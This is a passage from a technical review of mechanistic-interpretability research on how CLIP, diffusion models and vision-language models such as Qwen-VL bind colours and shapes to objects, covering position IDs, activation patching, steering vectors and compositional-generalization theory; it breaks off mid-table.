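Koishigarina and colleagues concluded that CLIP's encoders record which attribute belongs to which object, but that its matching step doesn't align the image and text representations of this information. To correct this, they multiplied the text vector by a matrix A, making the score v · (At). They trained A on pictures with correct and swapped captions and left both encoders unchanged. This raised accuracy from near chance to between 0.94 and 0.97 (last column of the table). The weights of the image and text probes also became much more similar. On CLEVR, their cosine similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.75.

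The gains on photographs were smaller. After training on COCO, the corrected model chose correctly on 74% of SugarCrepe's swapped captions, compared with 62% for the original CLIP and 75% for NegCLIP, which retrains the whole network. But a matrix trained without any swapped captions reached 69%, so more than half of the gain may come from further training on COCO, the collection from which SugarCrepe was made. The correction also reduced accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs from 56% to 46%.

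A more serious limitation is that the correction doesn't extend to new pairs. Koishigarina and colleagues tried it on a dataset by Lewis and colleagues that leaves some colour–shape pairs, such as brown cubes, out of training. Accuracy on those pairs was 1.3%, compared with 94.3% when they split the same data so that every pair appeared in training.

This isn't surprising, because the matrix has so many free parameters. CLEVR has only 24 coloured shapes, and the vectors have 768 dimensions. If the text encoder's 24 object vectors are linearly independent, some matrix maps each one to whatever image vector we choose for it. The matrix can therefore match the two encoders' vectors pair by pair, without any general rule for combining a colour with a shape.

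Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP doesn't seem to have such a rule, because its object vectors can't be predicted from separate vectors for colours and shapes. Misalignment thus describes the failures on familiar pairs well, but for new pairs the two encoders may have no common rule to align.

A single summary vector doesn't make this failure inevitable. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial two-object scenes, using the same kind of matching as CLIP, and tested them on objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models had to train on about half of them to bind the attributes of the rest. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. With 125,000, the largest setting, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share increased from 30% to 40%. In the main experiments, the models received lists of tokens rather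 than pictures, so their task was much easier than CLIP's.

Miranda and colleagues attribute the failure to comparing the whole picture with the caption through a single dot product. They cut each picture into overlapping crops and each caption into phrases such as "black cat", matched every phrase with its best crop, and averaged the scores. Without any change to the encoders, CLIP's score on the BiSCoR-Ctrl colours rose from 1.5% to 76.5%, and the giant SigLIP 2's from 6.0% to 96.2%. The encoders can therefore match single objects well, but the binding in this method comes from cropping the picture and splitting the caption.

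Their second experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer on COCO to compare CLIP's patch vectors with its word vectors, then tested it on all of BiSCoR-Ctrl, which also includes swaps of size, material and quantity. The score rose from 1.4% to 15.1%. The same transformer scored 1.2% when it received only the two summary vectors, and retraining all of CLIP on COCO left the score at 1.4%. Learning about pairings from local vectors therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar pictures better than learning from summary vectors, although 15.1% is still below the guessing rate.

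### Why linear probes fail in crowded scenes

Koishigarina and colleagues' high probe scores seem to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose linear probe recovered almost nothing from the summary token about which attributes belonged to which objects. The experiments differed in their encoders, the labels the probes had to predict, and the number of objects.

The choice of encoder explains little of the difference in results. Huang and colleagues' main experiment used DINOv2 instead of CLIP, but linear probes also work on DINOv2 when there are only two objects. When Uselis and colleagues rebuilt DINOv2's vectors for two-object scenes by adding up object vectors, probes identified the objects with 96% to 98% accuracy.

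The choice of label makes the gap look larger than it is. Koishigarina and colleagues' probe predicts the colour of an object known to be present, and could score 56% on CLEVR without any information about pairing. A probe without that information would score zero on Huang and colleagues' measure, which subtracts everything that follows from the features alone. The label is also harder to predict in crowded scenes. With 18 objects and six shapes, each shape appears in three colours on average, and the probe has to predict all of them. But none of this can explain the 96% in two-object scenes, which requires information about pairing.

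The remaining factor, the number of objects, probably explains most of the difference. Koishigarina and colleagues' scores for images fell as they added objects, even though the encoder stayed the same. The number of kinds of object may matter more than the total, because the search task worked even with 35 objects of only three kinds, whereas Huang and colleagues' 18 objects were all different.

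Interference between object vectors doesn't fully explain this, though. If the summary vector were exactly the sum of the objects' vectors, and the 64 possible object vectors were linearly independent, a linear probe could separate them however many were present. So either the summary vector stops being that sum in crowded scenes, or variation in things like position hides each object's small contribution. Uselis and colleagues confirmed that the object vectors add up this way only for scenes with two or three objects. None of these studies tested this directly by going from two to 18 different objects with the same encoder and label.

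### Colours that leak in generated pictures

Text-to-image generators also confuse pairings: a prompt for a red apple and a blue cup may produce one object in the other's colour, an error known as leakage. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, generated 400 pictures with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion from prompts that gave two objects a colour each. Three people unanimously accepted 18 pictures from version 1.5, 36 from version 2.0 and 252 from version 3. Some of the rejected pictures lacked an object, so not all the failures were leakage. *Draw and Tell* (2026) separates the causes, and found leakage in 17 of 31 rejected pictures with wrong colours from one version of the more recent FLUX.2 [klein].

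The same generators can work as classifiers. A diffusion model, the usual kind of generator, learns to remove noise from pictures with the help of a text prompt. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an existing picture and chooses the prompt that lets the model predict the noise best. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared one based on Stable Diffusion 2 with a contrastive model, OpenCLIP, that has the same text encoder. Each picture showed two fruits or vegetables, and the prompts named one of them in various colours, as in "a purple carrot and another object":

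| Colours in the picture | Model | Chose the right colour | Chose the other object's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | OpenCLIP | 11% | 87% |
| Natural | Diffusion classifier | 21% | 64% |
| Unnatural | OpenCLIP | 62% | 36% |
| Unnatural | Diffusion classifier | 62% | 34% |

Both models usually chose "purple carrot" for an ordinary orange carrot beside an eggplant. Fathi and colleagues propose that the word "carrot" already accounts for the orange in the picture, so the models use the colour word to account for the eggplant's purple. When the objects had unnatural colours, which their names don't predict, most of the answers were right. But both models still chose the other object's colour about a third of the time, so knowledge of usual colours can't be the only cause.

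## How do vision-language models keep objects apart when they answer questions?

Vision-language models keep objects apart mainly by location. When a question mentions a star, the model finds the star in the picture and passes its location to later layers as a pointer. Those layers use the pointer to retrieve the star's colour, or whatever else the question asks for, from the picture. The pointer depends very little on what the object looks like, much like the binding IDs that language models attach to words.

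### From patches to words

In a vision-language model, a projector converts the image encoder's spatial tokens into tokens that the language model can process alongside words. In Qwen2-VL, for example, each image token covers 28 by 28 pixels. The image tokens usually come before the question, and both pass through the same layers.

An image token on a small object already holds the object's colour and shape together, so the difficulty is finding the right token. The model has to search for it at the question's tokens, because text tokens can take in information from the image, but image tokens can't adapt to a question that comes after them.

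### Using location as an index

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) traced this search in Qwen2-VL in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. In a longer version of the paper, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. In the main task, the model is given a picture of several objects and completes a description that leaves one out. For a picture of an orange triangle and a purple triangle, the prompt might be "There is an orange triangle and a".

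The model completes the description in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. At the words "orange triangle", ID retrieval heads find the matching object in the picture and fetch its location, which the paper calls a position ID.
2. At the last token, ID selection heads use the locations already fetched to select the location of the remaining object.
3. Feature retrieval heads use the selected location to find the right image tokens, and fetch the colour and shape from them.

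Activations at the last token fit this sequence. In layer 19 of Qwen2-VL's 28 layers, they clustered by location, with colours and shapes mixed together. By layer 27, they clustered by the objects' features instead, with locations mixed together.

Assouel and colleagues found the heads by activation patching. Suppose the orange triangle is on the left. They ran the model on a second picture with the two triangles swapped, then copied the output of individual heads into the run on the first picture. "Purple" is the right answer for both pictures, so copying a head that carries the answer should have no effect. Copying a head that carries a location should make the model use the wrong side, so that it is more likely to say "orange" again. At the words for the described object, the heads with this effect were mostly in layers 12 to 16, and at the last token they were in layers 18 and 19. To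 find the feature retrieval heads, they replaced the purple triangle with a pink one in the same place and looked for heads whose copied output made the model favour "pink". These were mostly in layers 20 to 27.

Exchanging the locations is a more direct test, similar to Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of binding IDs. Assouel and colleagues showed a model pictures of four objects and asked for the colour of one of the shapes. They exchanged the locations of two objects by editing the image tokens' keys, the vectors that attention compares with a query to determine how much weight each token gets. The edit added and subtracted the average difference between the keys at the two locations. In layers 21 to 28, it made the model report the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. It was far less effective in earlier layers.

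Since one averaged difference works for many objects, the location part of a key must be much the same across objects. The 2026 experiments made this kind of edit before attention applied rotary position embeddings, so the image tokens' activations must themselves contain location information, in addition to what the model gets from token order.

The indices also work outside simple drawings. In realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, swapping the average vectors for "left" and "right" changed which animal the model described. The swap worked more than 79% of the time for all three groups of heads in all seven models, although these figures are for the best settings found in a search over the number of heads and the strength of the edit. In a counting task, disabling the 250 most important of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 2,560 heads reduced accuracy to zero, while disabling the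 500 least important left it close to 70%.

The Qwen models represent an object's location mostly relative to the other objects. Assouel and colleagues placed groups of four objects in different corners of a three-by-three grid, so that the central cell was the top left of one group and the bottom right of another. The Qwen models' activations matched an object's place in its group more closely than its place in the picture. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models.

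### Following the pointer in a newer model

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence in Qwen3-VL. They showed the model strips of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They designed each pair of runs so that copying a location, a request, a layout or a finished answer would produce a different letter in each case.

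| Step | Qwen2-VL (28 layers) | Qwen3-VL-8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the words with a place | ID retrieval heads, layers 12–16 | Binding heads, layers 15–21 |
| Carry the pointer to the answer's position | – | Relay heads, mostly layers 19–23 |
| Choose the next place | ID selection heads, layers 18–19 | No small set of heads, layers 20–25 |
| Read the features there | Feature retrieval heads, layers 20–27 | Gaze heads, layers 19–34 |

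Patching the binding heads shows how the matching works. These heads compare queries from the word "star" with keys from the image tokens. When the queries were replaced with those from a run with a question about a heart, the model usually gave the letter in its own picture's heart (81.0% of cases). When the image keys were replaced with those from another picture, it usually gave the letter in the panel where the star had been in that other picture (83.1%). Replacing both moved the complete pointer in 95.0% of cases. The letter still came from the model's own picture, so the heads had passed on the panel's location, not its contents.

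The gaze heads then read the letter. Copying the queries of 32 gaze heads redirected the answer in 74.0% of cases, compared with none for random heads. However, blocking the gaze heads' attention to the picture left 88.2% of answers unchanged, because tokens between the shape word and the answer also carried information about the letter. Blocking both routes left only 2.6% unchanged, so the model can fall back on those tokens when the gaze heads are blocked.

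When several panels match, the model also has to avoid repeating itself. Gandikota and colleagues tested three ways it might track its progress. They took a run in which the model had already written the letters from panels 2 and 4, and copied the activations at its last comma into a run that had written nothing and whose matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. The next answer should be panel 3 if the comma's activations encode that two answers are done, panel 1 if they encode exactly which panels are done, and panel 6 if they encode that everything up to panel 4 is done. With activations from layer 20, the model chose panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. Activations from layers 13 to 18 mostly led it to panel 3, so the comma appears to hold a count in these earlier layers and a location by layer 20.

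### When the index fails

Vision-language models make more binding errors when objects share features, and these errors might start in the first of the three stages. That stage searches by content, so "red square" partly matches every red object and every square. If the match is unclear, the later stages use an unclear location.

Assouel and colleagues compared scenes in which every object had its own colour and shape with scenes in which objects shared these features. One scene with shared features had nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. When objects shared features, the activations reflected location less clearly, both at the words for the described objects and at the last token. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the ID selection heads with the heads' average outputs for the missing object's location, taken from successful runs on scenes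 with distinct features.

| Model | Accuracy, distinct features | Accuracy, shared features | Shared features, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |

The table supports a weaker claim than Assouel and colleagues' conclusion that failures of the position IDs are responsible for binding errors. The edit recovered half of the lost accuracy in the smaller Qwen model, about 30% in two others and 11% in the smaller LLaVA model. Because the edit also gives the model the location of the right answer, the edit could correct an error from any earlier step. The remaining errors could come from the last stage, or from averages too imprecise to replace a good index.

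### Linking objects to text

The experiments so far used questions about things in the picture. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, looked for binding IDs that link a picture to a text. In their task, a model might be given a picture of a green sphere and a red cube, along with a text in which the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. To answer what the sphere contains, the model needs the picture to find the sphere's color and the text to find what the object of that color contains.

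They repeated Feng and Steinhardt's tests on LLaVA-OneVision-7B. When they replaced the sphere's image tokens with those of a cone from another picture, the model associated the cone with item P, even though its colour no longer matched the text. They then estimated the difference between the first and second IDs and exchanged them. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer:

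| IDs exchanged | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects in the picture | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Items in the text | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Colour words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects and items | 1.00 | 0.95 |

As in text, making both exchanges restored the original answers. Exchanging the colour words' IDs had no effect, presumably because the items already had the same IDs as the objects, and the model no longer needed the colour words to connect the two.

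These IDs could well be the same as the position IDs. The image tokens come before the text, so their tags must come from the picture and can't depend on which object the text mentions first. The two objects were also always in the same two places. Saravanan and colleagues swapped the objects' apparent token positions without changing the answers, but that rules out only the rotary embeddings, not any location information that the encoder has put into the activations. Testing the same objects in varied places would help to distinguish a location from a more abstract tag.

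### Where the location comes from

Neither set of experiments shows whether the encoder or the language model produces the index. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in five models. Most of the pictures had three objects in a row or column, and the models answered questions such as "Which colour is to the left of the green square?"

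They first confirmed that the last token contains a place before it contains an answer. When they copied the last token's activations from another run into Qwen2-VL-7B at layers 20 to 22, the model took the place from the other run but named the colour at that place in the current picture. From layer 23, it gave the other run's colour. Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in stories about drinks.

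They then trained linear probes on the encoder's output to tell which of the three places an object was in. The probes were almost perfect, and they also worked on the empty background. For example, they classified the strip of tokens above and below the left-hand square as "left".

Swapping the tokens of the left and right squares, while keeping the colours where they were, didn't reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answers, but swapping the whole strips did. Most of the location information the model uses for these questions therefore seems to come from the encoder, which spreads it over the background as well as the objects. This may also explain why Saravanan and colleagues' edits worked best when they included a margin of three tokens around each object.

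The strips may be a by-product of how encoders represent position. Gemma 3's encoder adds a position vector to every patch at the start, and its strips were there before the first attention layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder uses position only inside attention, and its strips took five to ten layers to form. Further tests showed that the encoder's output represents both absolute position and order among the objects.

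To see what the language model could do alone, Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's tokens with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, where guessing would give 33%. Exchanging only the squares' tokens now changed the answers in the middle layers, roughly 11 to 20, so the language model had produced its own representation of the order, which was almost entirely relative.

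Cui and colleagues call the language model's version a secondary, backup mechanism. The fall in accuracy may exaggerate how weak it is, because the edit marks all three squares as being in the middle rather than just erasing their location, which could mislead the language model. How much the encoder and the language model each contribute also varies between models. In Pixtral-12B, exchanging strips worked only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, the same layers where it worked after the encoder's information was removed. Pixtral seems to compute the order mostly in its language model, and it was right only 55% of the time on the coloured squares.

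The researchers also tried to strengthen the encoder's signal on COCO photographs by adding the probes' directions to every image token. With one strength for all pictures, this corrected 43% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors about spatial relations, while random directions corrected 13%. This suggests the directions matter in ordinary photographs too. But adding the same vector to every token doesn't directly increase the difference between left and right, so the reason the edit works is less clear than in the exchange experiments.

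### Do the accounts conflict?

The accounts mostly describe different stages. Cui and colleagues explain where the location information comes from, while Assouel and colleagues and Gandikota and colleagues explain how text tokens find and use it. Saravanan and colleagues show that location information can also connect an object to a fact that is only in the text.

Assouel and colleagues could redirect Qwen2-VL by editing only the tokens on the objects, but Cui and colleagues usually had to edit the background too. This disagreement is harder to resolve because the studies used different edits and asked different questions. Assouel and colleagues changed only the keys in the layers that do the final lookup, while Cui and colleagues replaced whole activations. Assouel and colleagues asked for the colour of a named shape, which requires finding one location. Cui and colleagues asked what was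 to the left of a square, which requires comparing locations, and the background may matter more for that. Trying both edits on the same questions would show which difference is responsible.

### Location compared with order in a text

Like a textual binding ID, the visual index is largely independent of content, and researchers can swap one index for another by adding and subtracting averaged vectors. Models also use visual indices and textual binding IDs in similar ways, first determining a location and then retrieving the content there.

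However, the tag and the index solve different parts of the binding problem. A textual tag pairs words at separate tokens, but in a picture, a square and its colour are already in the same place, so the index only has to specify that location. The index acts as a tag when the model has to connect the square with something elsewhere, such as an item in the text.

An object's location in a picture can also answer a question, such as which shape is on the left, whereas we learn nothing about Bob from his being in the second pair in a text. A picture has two dimensions, and its patches have positions before the language model processes anything, while a text's pairs get their order only as the model reads them.

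A picture has no natural order for listing its contents, so the model has to impose one. Given four objects in a regular grid, Qwen2-VL always described them in reading order, from top left to bottom right. Assouel and colleagues found that this order became less consistent when the objects were in irregular positions.

Training with images may also change how a model binds words. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared language models with their vision-language versions and found that binding became less positional and more symbolic after this training. In networks trained from scratch, images consistently caused this shift, but the resulting strategy depended on the image encoder and could vary with the random starting weights.

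## Is there one direction for a colour, whatever the object?

Changing an object's colour moves a network's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the object is, though the change isn't identical for every object. One vector per colour is usually enough to change the colour that a vision-language model reports. On simple pictures, untrained networks also show much of this shared structure, so training doesn't explain all of it.

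### Shared parts and interaction terms

To make the question precise, write the representation of an object o with colour c as a sum of four parts:

z(c,o) = m + u(c) + v(o) + i(c,o)

Here m is the average over all combinations of colour and object. The colour part u(c) is the average over all objects with colour c, minus m, and the object part v(o) is the average over all colours of object o, minus m. The interaction term i(c,o) is whatever remains. Any set of vectors can be split this way, so the important quantity is the size of the interaction terms.

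When a blue object becomes red, the object part cancels:

z(red,o) − z(blue,o) = u(red) − u(blue) + i(red,o) − i(blue,o)

If the interaction terms are zero, this difference is the same vector for apples, cars and everything else.

Suppose instead that the difference is (1.0, 0.2) for an apple and (1.0, −0.2) for a car. The shared part is the average, (1, 0), and the interaction is (0, 0.2) for the apple and (0, −0.2) for the car. The cosine similarity of the two differences is 0.96/1.04, or about 0.92, so they are nearly parallel. The interaction makes up 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of each difference's squared length.

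Steering the model by adding (1, 0) to its representation of a blue apple gives a vector that differs from the representation of a real red apple by 0.2 in the second coordinate. If later layers use only the first coordinate to tell red from blue, the model will still answer that the apple is red, and the same vector will work on the car. It would work even if the two differences were (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and have object-specific parts as large as the shared part. Successful steering therefore shows that the shared part is enough to change the answer, but not that there is no object-specific part.

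The object-specific part may be small and still matter a great deal for binding. If an encoder adds its objects into one vector, the difference between "red apple and blue car" and "blue apple and red car" is

(1.0, 0.2) − (1.0, −0.2) = (0, 0.4).

The shared part cancels completely. The 4% that made no difference to steering is now the only record of which object is red.

### Changing the colour of a rose

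Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for colour vectors in the vision-language models Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used the image tokens as they enter the language model. For each of six colours, they averaged the tokens from drawings that each showed one shape, in many positions, then subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length one. Averaging over different shapes mostly cancels the interaction terms, so this method finds the shared part of a colour whether or not an object-specific part also exists.

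To change colour A into colour B, they replaced every image token h with

h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B.

This replaces the token's component along A with one of the same size along B, so a token with little of colour A hardly changes.

They tested the vectors on 60 photographs, ten for each colour, each showing one main object. When a model named the object's colour correctly, they tried to make it report each of the other five colours instead, which made about 300 trials per model. The table shows how often the model reported the new colour, both with these vectors and with vectors from probes that Savietto and colleagues had trained to detect each colour.

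| Source of the colour vectors | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probes, after a further step (explained below) | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |

The averages came from flat drawings with a single shade of each colour, yet they also worked on photographs with varied lighting and objects. In one example, they made Qwen2.5-VL describe a red rose as blue.

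The probe directions failed even though the probes recognized the colours in new drawings with at least 99.6% accuracy. Savietto and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned shortcuts. But even without shortcuts, the best direction for detecting a colour can differ from the direction in which the colour changes the activations. Suppose a change of colour moves the activations by (1, 0) and a change of brightness moves them by (1, 1). A probe that ignores brightness needs weights proportional to (1, −1). These weights detect the colour perfectly, but adding them to the activations gives a point that no real change of colour would produce. The low scores are therefore not evidence against a shared colour direction. The two kinds of vector also came from different drawings, because the probes were trained on crowded scenes.

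Because the edit applies to every image token and each photograph has one main object, the experiment can't show whether the model could recolour one of two red objects. It also doesn't compare the shared vector with object-specific ones. If a red-to-blue vector measured only on roses worked better on roses than the average vector did, the model would be using the interaction terms. Success rates of 85% to 96% leave only a little room for such an improvement.

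Shape is harder to steer than colour. When Savietto and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs with questions about an object's shape, the averages succeeded in 19.7% of trials in Qwen2.5-VL, 1.1% in InternVL2.5 and 25.8% in Gemma 3. Success also depended heavily on the original shape, and in Qwen2.5-VL the change worked for 86% of stars but only 1% of squares. Savietto and colleagues suggest that neat drawn shapes are too unlike the shapes of real things, whereas drawn and photographed reds are much alike. Even if one direction works for every object's colour, there may not be one for every other property.

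### Vectors for coloured shapes

Savietto and colleagues also made a vector for each of 36 coloured shapes, such as "red square", and compared every pair. Two vectors were more similar if the objects had the same colour or the same shape than if they had neither in common. In Gemma 3, the similarities for "same colour", "same shape" and "neither" fell into three ranges that did not overlap, and it made little difference which colour or shape the objects had in common. The other two models showed the same pattern. These similarities track the models' errors in visual search.

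The pattern confirms that the vectors have shared parts for colour and shape, but it is a weak test for interactions. In an example with six evenly spaced colours and six evenly spaced shapes, the interaction could make up half of each vector's squared length, with colour and shape contributing a quarter each. Two objects with the same colour but different shapes would then have a cosine similarity of 0.10, and two that share neither would have a similarity of −0.08. Without the interaction, the figures would be 0.40 and −0.20. The vectors form separate groups in both cases, so the grouping alone doesn't show how large the interaction is.

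One of the paper's methods also assumes part of the answer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Savietto and colleagues applied it to the 36 probe vectors and kept only the first ten directions. They chose ten because, if colour and shape simply add up, the vectors need five directions for the differences among six colours and five for the differences among six shapes. Interaction terms could take up another 25 directions, so keeping only ten leaves little room for them, and the resulting vectors are bound to look more like sums than the originals did. The averages formed the same groups without this step, so they are better evidence.

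In another steering test, the researchers tried to make each model report one coloured shape as another in drawings with up to 40 objects. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object in the picture. Steering with the averages succeeded in 78.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL, 75.3% in Gemma 3 and 35.9% in InternVL2.5.

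Savietto and colleagues suggest from these results that the models bind colour and shape by addition, but the test doesn't establish this, because the "red square" vector came from pictures of red squares and so includes any interaction between red and square. A test of addition would build the vector from parts measured on other objects, such as red from red circles and square from blue squares. The third object also never shared a colour or shape with the old one, so we don't know whether removing a red square would also remove a red circle.

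The PCA step provides some indirect evidence for addition. The plain probe vectors almost never worked in this test (0% to 2%), but after PCA they succeeded in 44.2% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL, 46.8% in InternVL2.5 and 17.9% in Gemma 3. If the models relied mainly on interactions, removing most of those interactions should have made the vectors worse. However, dropping the weaker directions may also have removed noise from the probes.

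### Why new combinations favour a shared direction

A network can recognize a purple car without having encountered one before if it represents purple in the same way on cars as on other things. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that under certain conditions this is the only way. They consider a fixed encoder and linear probes trained on only some combinations of properties, and set three requirements:

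- **Divisibility:** the probes can give every possible combination of answers.
- **Transferability:** probes trained on any permitted selection of combinations classify all the others correctly too.
- **Stability:** the probes assign the same probabilities whichever permitted selection they trained on.

The theorem covers properties with two values each and probes trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. If the encoder meets all three requirements, every representation must be a sum of one part per property, with no interaction terms. Changing different properties must also move the representation in directions at right angles to each other. With k properties there are 2ᵏ combinations. The theorem holds if the permitted selections are all the sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. It also holds for selections of only k + 1 combinations, made up of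 a starting combination and k others that each differ from it in a single property.

With two colours and two shapes, both rules permit any three of the four combinations, and the argument is short:

1. Gradient descent on this loss moves the boundary between red and blue towards the position that leaves the widest gap between them. In any selection of three, one colour appears only once, and that lone example must be at the edge of the gap.
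2. Each of the four combinations is the lone example of its colour in one of the selections. Stability requires the same boundary every time, so the red square and the red circle are equally far from it, and so are the blue square and the blue circle. Changing the shape therefore moves the activations parallel to the colour boundary.
3. The widest-gap boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two colours. Together with the same facts about the shape boundary, this means that the step from blue square to red square has the same direction and length as the step from blue circle to red circle. The interaction terms are therefore zero.
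4. The colour step is perpendicular to the colour boundary and the shape step is parallel to it, so the two steps are at right angles.

The converse also holds. In the same setting, an encoder whose parts add up and are at right angles meets all three requirements.

The word "requires" in the title depends heavily on stability. Uselis and colleagues construct examples without stability where linear probes classify every combination correctly, although a sum of parts explains only 32% of the variation. Similarly, a probe that reads the first coordinate works on both the apple and the car, even though their interaction terms aren't zero. A network can therefore recognize new combinations despite some interaction, but probes trained on different selections won't agree exactly.

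The theorem also allows each picture only one value per property, as if every picture contained a single object. If an encoder uses the code the theorem requires and adds several objects into one vector, the vector no longer shows which properties belong to which object.

### How close real encoders come to a sum

Uselis and colleagues then tested how closely an encoder's vector for a picture matches a sum of vectors, one for each of the picture's property values. They tested encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three collections of pictures that vary several properties independently, such as an object's shape, colour, size and position. They first kept only the directions that linear probes used for these properties, and rescaled them so that each varied by the same amount. For each value of each property, they averaged the resulting vectors over all pictures with that value.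 They then added up the averages for each picture's values and compared the sum with the picture's own vector.

The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the trained encoders, compared with 12% to 42% in an untrained one. All three collections have one picture for each combination, so whatever the sums leave out is interaction by definition. For the trained encoders, that is also 40% to 60%, which can't be compared with the 4% in the example of the apple and the car because the rescaling gives weak directions as much weight as strong ones. The figures also cover interactions among all the properties, not just those between colour and object.

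Directions for different properties were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained encoder. As the theorem would suggest, encoders whose vectors were closer to a sum also did better when probes were tested on combinations missing from the probes' training data. But this is only a correlation, and better training may improve both.

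The partial fit agrees with *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, where vectors predicted from separate parts gave the right colours and shapes but almost never identified the objects. A half-additive code can be enough to recognize that something is red but still leave out most of what distinguishes a red square from a red circle.

### Colours form a loop

Hue varies continuously, so a network doesn't need an unrelated direction for each colour. Savietto and colleagues made vectors for 100 hues, which formed a closed loop with the greens bunched together. When the models had to choose which of several colours was most similar to a target, their confidence correlated more strongly with the similarity of the vectors (0.78 to 0.84) than with distance on the colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66).

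Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, tested whether different shapes have the same loop. Sun drew six shapes in 72 hues and recorded how a network's features changed with the hue h. For each shape, one can write the features as

z(h) = mean + (a₁ cos h + b₁ sin h) + (a₂ cos 2h + b₂ sin 2h) + …

As the hue goes once around the colour wheel, the first bracket traces an ellipse once and the second traces an ellipse twice. The vectors a₁ and b₁ span a plane, as do a₂ and b₂.

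Sun's most detailed results are for an early stage of YOLO11n, a small object-detection network. There the first two brackets accounted for 84% to 88% of the variation with hue. Their planes were nearly the same for all six shapes (a cosine of at least 0.96, or an angle of at most about 16 degrees). The amplitudes, or how far the features moved within those planes, differed between shapes.

So the shapes share the directions for hue but not the distances. Cosine similarity can't detect this kind of interaction. Suppose that changing blue to red moves the features of a circle by 1.0 and those of a star by 0.7, in the same direction. The cosine between the two changes is 1, but each change differs from their average of 0.85 by 0.15, and this difference is the interaction. Some of the differences that Sun found may reflect size, because the features are averages over the whole picture and a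 star covers less of it than a circle.

A loop also means that the direction for a change of hue depends on the starting colour. Sun compared ways of predicting a recoloured picture's features from the original's. At the five places tested, using a separate step for each 40-degree segment of the colour wheel did 1.6 to 15.9 times better than leaving the features unchanged. The best method with a single rule for the whole wheel did worse than leaving them unchanged. One vector could change red to blue for every shape, but no single vector could turn every starting hue by 90 degrees.

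The loops become less simple in deeper layers. From the first to the last stage of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the share of the first two brackets fell from 93% to 65%. In the base version of DINOv2, it fell from 94% to 50%. Sun also trained a readout of hue on four shapes and tested it on two other shapes, using hues that weren't in the training set. In DINOv2, the typical error rose from 3 degrees after the first layer to 36 degrees after the last, compared with about 90 degrees for guessing. The colour code that the shapes share seems easiest to read early in the network.

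Sun also gives a reason to be careful with purely geometric measures. In 15 of the 42 combinations of network, layer and transformation, a random rotation of the features scored best at moving them in the right direction, but each time it made the network's output worse than leaving them unchanged. Steering experiments avoid this problem because they measure what the model does.

### How much of this comes from training?

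Sun found that the first two brackets accounted for 97.6% of the variation with hue in an untrained network, compared with 86.8% in the trained one. The comparison used a single random starting point, but the result makes sense because rotating the hue moves a pixel's red, green and blue values around the same loop whether the pixel is in a circle or a star. A network with random weights passes on much of this structure. Training seems to complicate a colour code that is already present.

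Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give a more general reason why untrained networks can look organized in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* A network with random weights computes many functions of its input. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of the picture, so a linear probe can succeed even though the network has learned nothing. They prove this for a standard type of random features. The number of features needed grows in proportion to the number of properties and inversely with the acceptable error.

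To test whether this matters at realistic sizes, they ran the same probes on trained encoders and on untrained encoders of the same design. The table shows how much of the variation in the properties the probes predicted. 3D Shapes contains computer-generated pictures of one object in a room, and its properties include the hues of the object, the wall and the floor. SVG-World contains drawings of several people and animals, whose positions the probes had to predict.

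| Pictures | DINOv3, trained | DINOv3, untrained | CLIP, trained | CLIP, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3D Shapes, new combinations | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
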